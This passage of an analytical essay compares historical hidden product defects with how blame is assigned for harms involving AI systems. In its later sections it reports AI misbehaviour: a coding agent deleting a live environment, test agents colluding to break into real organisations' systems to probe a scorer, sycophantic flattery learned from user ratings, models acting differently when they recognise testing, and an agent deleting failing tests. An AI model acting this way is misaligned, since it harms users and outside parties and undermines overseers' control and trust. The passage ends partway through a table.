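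A second similar accident makes coincidence less plausible. If the first 737 MAX crash had come from a blunder so rare that the fleet should see one every 20 years on average, the chance of another within 19 weeks, the actual gap, would be about 1.8%. If a defect caused a crash every six months on average, the chance would be about 52%. With these invented rates, the second crash multiplies the odds of a defect over a blunder by nearly 29. That is strong evidence, but it became available only after the second crash had killed 157 people.

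Reproducing a fault on demand shows that a machine can fail that way, but not that it did in a particular accident, such as Jean Bookout's. Failing to reproduce a fault proves less. Leveson and Turner point out that engineers can always attribute a software error to a passing hardware fault, because software acts by sending commands to hardware. Only a record of the program's internal state can show which one occurred. The Therac-25's users asked for a printed record and for access to the source code. AECL replied that the machine had too little memory to produce the record, and it refused access to the code.

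Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence of what it knew and when, which no outside test can supply. In the GM case, they also let a lawyer question the engineer under oath about two different switches with the same part number.

An independent investigator has less reason to protect the product, so NASA's failure to find an electronic fault that could make Toyota's cars accelerate on their own is stronger evidence than Toyota's own denial would have been. Independent reviewers also catch mistakes. When AECL submitted its final test results for the Therac-25, an FDA reviewer noticed that the data "prove the exact opposite result" and that the repair apparently did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and agreed to repeat the tests.

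Insiders and rivals know where to look for defects, though their motives are a reason to check their claims. Ford and Firestone each produced useful evidence against the other. Engineers inside the organisations identified the danger at Three Mile Island before the accident, and the design's role at Chernobyl within days, but they warned colleagues and superiors who had reasons not to act. Insiders' knowledge shortens the delay in exposing a defect only if it reaches someone outside the organisation.

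A foreign regulator can look at the same evidence without having approved the product, and may know about local cases. Several grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. No acknowledgement in the table resulted mainly from a foreign regulator acting alone, but Firestone's might have come sooner if American officials had known that Ford was replacing tyres abroad. In a 2011 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA shared little information with other countries and so had fewer chances to spot defects.

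### What the car databases missed

The United States has two main systems for pooling reports on car safety. The older is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which collects data on fatal crashes from police roadside forms. 99% Invisible reports that anyone can use it, and that car companies, safety campaigners and regulators search it for patterns. But it covers only fatal crashes, and officers use the form to give a crash's "primary cause", which leaves little room to record a hidden defect.

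The second is the TREAD Act's early-warning system. Every quarter, manufacturers send NHTSA counts of warranty claims, complaints and property damage, sorted by component. They also send a report on each claim involving a death or injury, and technical reports on certain other failures. NHTSA's defects office looks for trends in this data and in the complaints that drivers send it directly.

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, harshly criticizes how manufacturers reported problems to NHTSA and how the agency oversaw them. Manufacturers had 24 codes for reporting problems in vehicles with perhaps 15,000 components, and some wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect their records, and the head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system".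 One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file the required reports for about ten years after NHTSA first noticed they were missing.

Drivers' complaints were NHTSA's main source of information about possible defects. In 2014, one employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day. He spent roughly half his time on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He passed about 10% on for further review.

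A more basic flaw in the statistics was that NHTSA had not worked out what its tests would show if no car had a defect. Without that baseline, it could not tell a real cluster of complaints from chance. Suppose a typical model gets four complaints a quarter. Chance alone will produce eight or more in about 5% of quarters, so checking 100 such models will give about five false alarms each time.

NHTSA had received plenty of evidence about the GM switch. In March 2005 GM forwarded a report from an employee whose Cobalt had stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder. GM filed it under "Engine and Engine Cooling", and filed a similar report in 2007 under "Electrical". NHTSA's contractors had filed a driver's complaint about a Saturn Ion partly under headlight switches. In June 2007 GM sent NHTSA the Wisconsin trooper's report that linked the ignition to the airbags. Two NHTSA employees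 read it without noting the link. One saw that the car's recorder had logged the ignition position as "accessory", but decided that the airbags had failed because of the long gap between impacts.

These papers are easier to pick out in hindsight from the roughly 15,600 technical reports that GM submitted on the recalled cars over eleven years. Still, pooling reports is supposed to make such papers easier to spot at the time, and it can't if people file the same fault under engines, electrics and headlights.

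### Why hospitals kept user errors to themselves

The FDA collects reports of device problems in MAUDE, a database the public can search. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report problems, while doctors and patients can choose to. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report contains the device, the date, the type of event (malfunction, injury or death), a short account of it, and the manufacturer's comments.

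Before manufacturers had to report device problems, the FDA heard about almost none of them. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) is based on a national survey of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device in 1984. The FDA had not heard about 99% of these problems. Hospitals had told no one outside the hospital about roughly half of them, and were more likely to report a problem if they blamed the manufacturer than if they blamed the user.

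Blaming the operator first can hide the evidence that would show whether the blame was fair. If a confusing pump leads nurses in 50 hospitals to make the same mistake, and each hospital blames its own nurse, the reports that would reveal the pattern stay inside those hospitals.

Requiring manufacturers to report problems with medical devices helped less than Congress had hoped. In the requirement's first years, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year (GAO 1989). A 1990 law extended the requirement to hospitals. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) records almost four times as many reports from manufacturers as before, but concludes that the FDA still had no early warning, because it did not systematically ensure that anyone dealt with the reports promptly.

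The FDA also kept many reports out of public view. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes an arrangement, dating from about 2000, that let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions to an internal database. The FDA had a sensible reason, since about 15 employees were reading thousands of nearly identical reports a month. But in 2016 the public database received only 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1% of the total, while the internal one received nearly 10,000.

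Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, did search it after a stapler locked up during an operation, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A surgeon who believes he is the only one to have had a malfunction may well suspect his own technique. In one lawsuit over a stapler, the manufacturer argued that the surgeon had used it improperly, and the case ended in a confidential settlement. The FDA released 5.7 million of the hidden reports in June 2019.

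Late reporting is a more recent problem. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. They filed 71% of the reports within the legal limit of 30 days. About 600,000 were late, including 1,004 about deaths. Infusion pumps were among the devices with many late reports. The headline figure of over 1.2 million missed deadlines appears to include 685,000 reports without valid dates, some of which may have been on time.

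### A reason for pilots to report

American aviation has a system that rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. It grew out of a 1974 airline crash that revealed how little information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence, set up the programme, but NASA collects the reports so that the FAA doesn't learn who wrote them.

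A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else describes an incident on a form that has a strip with their name on it. NASA stamps the strip, sends it back as a receipt, and keeps no copy. Analysts then remove anything else that could identify the people involved. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the reporter gets in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if:

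- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The immunity is limited. NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them, so the system is best at collecting reports of near misses. Fitts and Jones had also kept their reports anonymous, but they had to ask pilots for them. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 (NASA, 2021). Airline crews filed more than half of the reports in 2020.

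Few outsiders see most of this material. Analysts put only an estimated 13% of reports from 2008 to 2011 in the public database, and the programme's director told the Flight Safety Foundation that at some point there was no money to add more. Staff send out about four alerts or notices a week, but the programme has no authority to order a repair, according to NASA's *Program Outputs*. The reward may also skew the reports, because a pilot who has broken an altitude limit has a stronger reason to write in than one who found a display confusing but broke no rule.

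### Do lawsuits expose defects or bury them?

Lawsuits both expose and conceal evidence of hidden defects, often in the same case. Lawyers for an injured person can obtain a manufacturer's internal documents before trial, but a judge's protective order usually keeps them confidential. The documents can become public when someone files them with the court or uses them at trial. If the judge seals the filings and the parties settle, the evidence stays hidden.

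Reuters journalists Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress in *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century* that judges had allowed sealed filings in at least 65% of federal product liability cases between 2006 and 2016. That figure overstates how often judges sealed safety evidence, because some of those filings would have contained medical records or genuine trade secrets. The reporters therefore reviewed 115 of the largest groups of cases from the previous 20 years by hand. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them, and in 85% of those they gave no reason. Claims Journal counts 55 such groups and reports that only three had protective orders that specifically allowed the parties to share information.

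The injured person's lawyers often agree to secrecy. Fighting it takes time and costs their clients money, and judges want to clear crowded dockets. Companies with very damaging documents also have the most to gain from a confidential settlement, so the cases settled this way may be more revealing than those that reach a verdict.

The trigger of Remington's Model 700 hunting rifle is the clearest example. An accidental shooting looks like careless handling, and from the early 1980s judges repeatedly sealed evidence that the trigger could misfire. In 2014 a judge in Missouri refused to seal the evidence, and the documents showed that Remington had known about the fault since the late 1940s. By then nearly 200 people had died in shootings blamed on the trigger. Remington then recalled the rifles.

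Lawsuits had uncovered this evidence some thirty years before the public saw it. The lawyers on each side got an answer, but other rifle owners and the authorities could not use the evidence. The GM switch and Horizon cases turned out better because the evidence led to a recall of the GM cars and a public judgment on Horizon. However, lawsuits with outcomes like these are the ones people hear about.

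Judges can bring hidden defects to light by unsealing court records, which requires no new science or investigators. For about a decade, courts sealed records showing that GM knew stronger roofs would save lives in rollovers. In 2004 a Los Angeles judge released them to plaintiffs who wanted to show them to regulators. The federal government tightened its roof standard in 2009, and Reuters (2019) reports that the tougher rules took effect in 2016, after a long campaign by Paula Lawlor to publicise the evidence. Nobody can say how much the documents contributed to the change, but regulators could not have considered them while they were sealed.

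## Who is being blamed for harms involving AI systems now?

Companies have mostly blamed the user when a product they sell was involved in the harm. Tesla blamed a driver, OpenAI blamed a teenager who had killed himself, and Amazon blamed one of its own engineers. Developers have been more willing to blame the AI model when the problem arose in their own tests or before anyone had sued. Most of the legal cases are unfinished, and in the best-known Tesla case the driver was also at fault.

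### The driver who dropped his phone

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

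McGee accepted responsibility and settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial. Tesla said McGee was entirely at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* quotes Tesla's complaint that the other side was "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility".

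The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, agreed that McGee had been negligent but argued that Tesla was also at fault, because it had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads. The feasible alternative design was therefore a limit on where the system would switch on. He also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people, and Tesla's marketing supported that argument. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla advertisement, made with staged footage, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

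In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. If that is 33% of their losses, the whole comes to

$42.6 million / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

so each percentage point of fault that Tesla could have moved to McGee was worth about $1.3 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which did not depend on the percentages and made up more than four-fifths of the total.

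Tesla's supporters concentrate on that second sum. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for this pro-business group stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. It did, but a company can behave recklessly and still be less to blame for a crash than a driver who wasn't looking at the road. In U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition of business groups raises the better objection that the verdict would require carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Juries do judge such features with hindsight, but collapsible steering columns were not standard until 1967 either.

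Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, is pending. In September the victims' side told that court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla still blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

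Few other juries are likely to divide the fault in such a case soon, because Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot suits since the verdict. It settled another in September 2026, over a Model S that hit a fire engine at about 70 mph in 2023, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report in Chinese.

Drivers can also wrongly blame the software. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot was on, and the victim's family sued the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This looks much more like the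 Audi and Toyota cases than Key Largo. The finding leaves open why the driver pressed the pedal and whether a car should accelerate at full power towards a house.

### "Misuse, unauthorised use"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later discussed suicide with it and died in April 2025. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed that August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, claimed design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions. The Daily Journal quoted one of their lawyers calling the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

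OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death and that, to the extent that anything had, the cause was his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company relied on its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

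This is a misuse defence much like GM's argument that cars are not meant to collide, and it has a similar weakness. A company that writes a rule against a kind of conversation has evidently foreseen it. The conversations are also common. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its users discuss suicide in a given week, according to Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, a Romanian report that puts the number of users at about 800 million:

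800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI published the estimate after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what the company knew beforehand. But it suggests that conversations about suicide are a predictable part of chatbot use, just as crashes are a predictable part of driving.

The company had stronger evidence on causation. It said that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back to the age of 11, and that he had asked people around him for help and they had ignored him. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). That last figure can support either side, because the software evidently detected signs of danger repeatedly and the conversations continued. An interlock would have ended them or brought in a person. It is not obvious that this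 would have been safer, since cutting off a suicidal teenager could also do harm.

About four and a half months after Adam's death, and after the Raines had sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in very long conversations. This weakness is a latent condition in the strict sense, because a brief test would never reveal it. OpenAI was describing the product in general and has not accepted that the weakness contributed to Adam's death. The company also introduced parental controls and other protections for teenagers.

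Outsiders can't yet assess any of this properly because the chat logs OpenAI cited are under seal. ISMP Canada could have other nurses test the Edmonton pump, but nobody can ethically expose other teenagers to the same conversations. Researchers could replay Adam's messages to the same model and see how often it gives similar replies, but that wouldn't show how the replies affected him. John Wihbey, a Northeastern University professor quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, thinks it will be hard to prove how a technology harmed a particular person.

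### What the courts have decided so far

Courts have decided very little about blame. On 3 February 2026 a California judge ordered that one court handle twelve suits over ChatGPT together, including the Raines' (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

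The main legal question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. A federal judge in Florida considered the same question in May 2025, in a suit over a 14-year-old boy who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She ruled that the app is a product as far as the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its design shows mostly in what it writes. The case settled before the court ruled on whether the design was defective, according to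 Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

The misuse defence is harder to make in some of the other suits. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but his mother was a bystander, like Naibel Benavides. Her estate and his are suing separately. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case merely because the mother's was already under way, reasoning that whether the chatbot encouraged violence against others is a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

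In other suits the user meant to do harm, so the user is plainly to blame, though not necessarily alone. Families of people killed or hurt in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University say that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss those claims (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a threat (Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Since nobody doubts who fired the gun in such cases, the plaintiffs' better argument is that a second safeguard was missing.

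Many of the earlier suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. A newer case suggests that the problem may extend beyond that model, if the allegations hold up. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after GPT-4o was retired. His father says that ChatGPT's philosophical talk convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

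### Amazon's engineer and Amazon's agent

The Kiro case involved no physical harm, but the dispute between the two explanations is unusually clear. Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which carries out software tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption of about 13 hours at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem, and that it had responded by deleting and recreating the environment it was working in.

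Amazon blamed the outage on "user error", not AI. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, so the agent could make the change without a second person's approval. Amazon also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that the outage affected a single service in one region.

Both accounts can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon's comparison with other tools seems weak because an ordinary tool deletes an environment when an engineer tells it to, whereas an agent with a repair to do picks the method itself. Nobody has reported that the engineer asked for a deletion. Judging which explanation matters more would require knowing how often Kiro picks such a drastic repair and how often human engineers with the same permissions do. Without those figures, "user error" is an accurate description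 but not enough to judge the agent by.

Amazon then required a second engineer to review access to live systems, so it no longer relies on one engineer to catch the agent's mistakes. The rule isn't an admission that Kiro was at fault, because Amazon would have needed it whichever explanation was right. Amazon has kept to its own explanation, which it had reason to prefer because it sells Kiro to other companies.

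### Misconfigured tests and misbehaving models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within about a week, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. Later that month, its competitor Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anthropic said the evaluations had been misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency.

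No customer was using these models, so the developers' own staff were the operators. "The test was misconfigured" is therefore a finding of operator error in which the operator and the manufacturer are the same company. It still matters whether that is the whole explanation, because the alternative calls for a different repair:

| | The test was misconfigured | The model behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
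| What it explains | How the model could reach a real company | Why it broke in |
| The repair | Isolate the test properly | Change the training, or hold the model back |
| Evidence that would favour it | Other models do the same in the same faulty test | The model also exceeds its limits in tests with no such fault |

When a model is asked to attack a practice target and somebody has connected it to a real one by mistake, the misconfiguration may explain almost all of what happened, because the model did what its testers asked but to the wrong target. A misconfiguration explains much less if the model attacks something that nobody asked it to attack.

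The Hugging Face incident looks closer to the second kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Better isolation would have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face but would not have removed their interest in the scorer. METR inferred this motive from the agents' messages and actions, and it is less certain than the break-in.

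When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he blamed the company's culture rather than the test or the model. He called the attack the foreseeable result of putting growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had worked thoroughly and openly to understand and correct the models' misbehaviour, and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem. Both statements appear in a Lithuanian report from tv3.lt, *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

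Pusateri's reply suggests that naming the model is not always more honest than blaming a user, because a company can name the model and still make itself look less responsible by treating the model's behaviour as an unsolved problem for the whole industry. In the mock-juror experiment, some of the AI's blame shifted to the victim or the user. The Hugging Face case had no user, so OpenAI has fewer people to shift blame to.

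### Two models that OpenAI held back

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company soon published an explanation in which it attributed the behavior to the training.

During training, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. In simplified form:

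reward = main score + w × user rating

Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main score and 0.5 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the weight w on the user score is 1, the honest answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. If w is 2, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.2 to 2.0. This invented example shows how a model can learn to flatter people even when every part of its training works correctly. OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because the measured results looked good.

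OpenAI blamed its own training for the chatbot's flattery within about a week, faster than any acknowledgement in the historical cases. It could have said instead that users who took the flattery seriously were using the chatbot improperly. But millions of people could see the fault, and the company could easily restore the previous version. No one had yet sued over the update, and it can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release.

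OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This kind of evidence suggests a problem with the model rather than with a single test. OpenAI also acknowledged the problem before the model had caused any known harm, which did not happen in any of the older cases. But OpenAI was by then under pressure over Hugging Face, so the decision may not show what it would do in a quieter year.

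These examples suggest that developers are quick to name a model as the cause when no one was harmed and no user came between the model and the outcome. There are too few examples to prove this, and OpenAI's quick finding about Hugging Face, a real victim, counts somewhat against it.

### A faulty feature or the wrong objective?

Most of the lawsuits allege that a product had a bad feature or lacked a good one, for example that Autopilot switched on where it shouldn't have, or that ChatGPT kept talking when it should have stopped. A system can have these defects without having a misaligned objective. As far as anyone has shown, Autopilot was keeping to its lane and speed in Key Largo, as Tesla had designed it to do.

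Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to classify. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. If the states are right, the models behaved as OpenAI intended, and the objection is to that intention. By OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, training produced a result the company did not want, which is misalignment. Edelson's reply that ChatGPT behaved as programmed agrees with the states' view. Sycophantic answers are consistent with both accounts, so the evidence that could decide between them is in OpenAI's internal records, which these lawsuits may reveal.

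Lawyers have a practical reason to focus on a product's features. A feasible alternative design is much easier to describe if it is an age check or an automatic end to a conversation than if it is a training method that would have given the model better aims.

A few claims go further. The eight states raise the problem of agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In November 2026 a group of non-profits asked a San Francisco court to halt the most advanced AI development at five companies. They cite warnings from the companies' leaders and the models that escaped from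 tests. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked in September for an order against developing new models without outside oversight, and that request is still pending.

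## Does the precedent hold for AI systems that pursue objectives?

The precedent probably holds for who gets blamed first. When an AI system harms somebody, the company that made it will often begin by attributing the harm to something the user did. The older cases are a weaker guide to how soon anyone will find the real cause, because a developer can run the same model thousands of times but can't open it up and find a broken part. They are least useful for predicting how severe the harm could become.

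### Predictions that could fail

The historical cases suggest what to expect when an AI system harms somebody while a customer is using it:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The developer's first account will cite the user's prompt, permissions or breach of the terms of use | In half or more of such cases, the first account names the model's training or behaviour |
| The developer will change its safeguards before it admits any fault | Developers usually admit the fault first, or at the same time |
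| Showing that the design contributed will take pooled cases or access by outsiders | Developers usually show it themselves from a single case, without pressure from a lawsuit, a regulator or a rival |

The Raine, Tesla and Amazon cases can't test the prediction about first accounts, because they helped suggest it. A fair test would use new cases, picked by a rule fixed in advance, such as the next ten that a particular news agency reports. If developers were equally likely to start with the user or the model, eight or more of the ten accounts would start with the user only about 5% of the time. But even ten out of ten would show only what companies say, and some of those users would be at fault, as drivers who pressed the wrong pedal were.

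The prediction about safeguards is too easy to satisfy as it stands, because a careful company would also act before it finished investigating. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). At the end of August, the company still attributed the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment and said a deeper analysis was under way (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A gap of weeks during an investigation is not a sign of concealment. GM, by contrast, improved its ignition switch nearly eight years before it recalled the old ones, so the length of the gap is more informative than the order of events.

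Early evidence gives some support to the prediction about pooled cases and outside access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The search missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside investigator, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to SecurityWeek. Both discoveries followed outside prompting, although Anthropic did the searching and published the results itself. The incidents also occurred in the company's own tests, with no customer to blame, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when a customer could be blamed.

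### Logs and repeated runs

Nobody knows what the Therac-25's console displayed when the machine burned its first victim. An AI agent usually leaves a log of what it read, wrote and did, and investigators can search millions of lines of it months later. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents:

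141,006 / 3 ≈ 47,000 runs per incident

Someone who looked at 1,000 of the runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing a break-in if the runs had all been alike, but they were not.

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a crime to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not notice for 72 days. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened. Both figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, which has an interest in making the problem look serious. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the Philadelphia police also complained about the delay. The victims did not have the developers' logs, much as Toyota drivers could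 not read their cars' source code.

Investigators can also repeat a task far more often with a model than with people. ISMP Canada tested five nurses on the Edmonton pump, whereas a developer can give a model the same task 1,000 times in an afternoon. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that experts at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, said AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a model may give different outputs under similar conditions. This is much less of a problem for measuring how often a model fails than for recreating one particular event. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a single replay will probably show nothing, but 300 replays have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure.

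Replaying an incident requires the original model, prompt and tools. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders may be unable to run it, just as nobody could examine the switches in GM cars that scrapyards had crushed. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, therefore recommends specifying what data developers must keep.

Developers can also test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what such tests found. However, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised they were being tested.

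### When the prompt and the model act together

A pump's keypad is the same for every user, but a model's behaviour depends on what the user asks for, so it can be hard to separate the user's contribution from the design's. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a comprehensive report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents can't be sued, and the user and the developer each have a decent argument. The user never asked for the copying and probably did not foresee it, and the developer can reply that it sold a general tool with plenty of lawful uses.

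Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of who influenced what, covering the developer, anyone who later adjusted the model, the company that deployed it and the user. Courts would also examine how the system pursued goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence of what the people behind it intended and foresaw, and how much care they took. This seems sensible, but the developer would hold most of the evidence, and a graph alone doesn't show how much each influence mattered.

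The defect is also harder to locate. AECL repaired one lethal fault in the Therac-25 by changing how the program set a single variable. A large model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no programmer wrote an instruction to copy the copyrighted material. To remove such behaviour, a developer usually has to change the training and see whether the result is better.

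Proving a design defect requires showing a feasible alternative design. Chapanis had one for the bomber controls, since the C-47 already kept its levers apart. But if no developer knows how to train a model without some dangerous tendency, a lawyer can't point to a safer model that the company should have built. The alternative may then have to be safeguards around the model, such as tighter permissions or an interlock. The company could also have waited to sell the model, though courts may be reluctant to count waiting as an alternative design.

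### Swapping the prompt and the model

Repeated runs offer a way to study joint causes. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass all its tests, which are short checks that the program gives the right answers. In some runs the agent deletes the failing tests instead of repairing the program. The programmer's request was loose, because it did not rule this out. The agent also did something that hardly any programmer would want. A swap test changes one of these at a time and counts the failures. The numbers here are invented:

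| What changes | Runs with deleted tests, out of 1,000 | Fewer than baseline | Share of baseline failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 80 | | |
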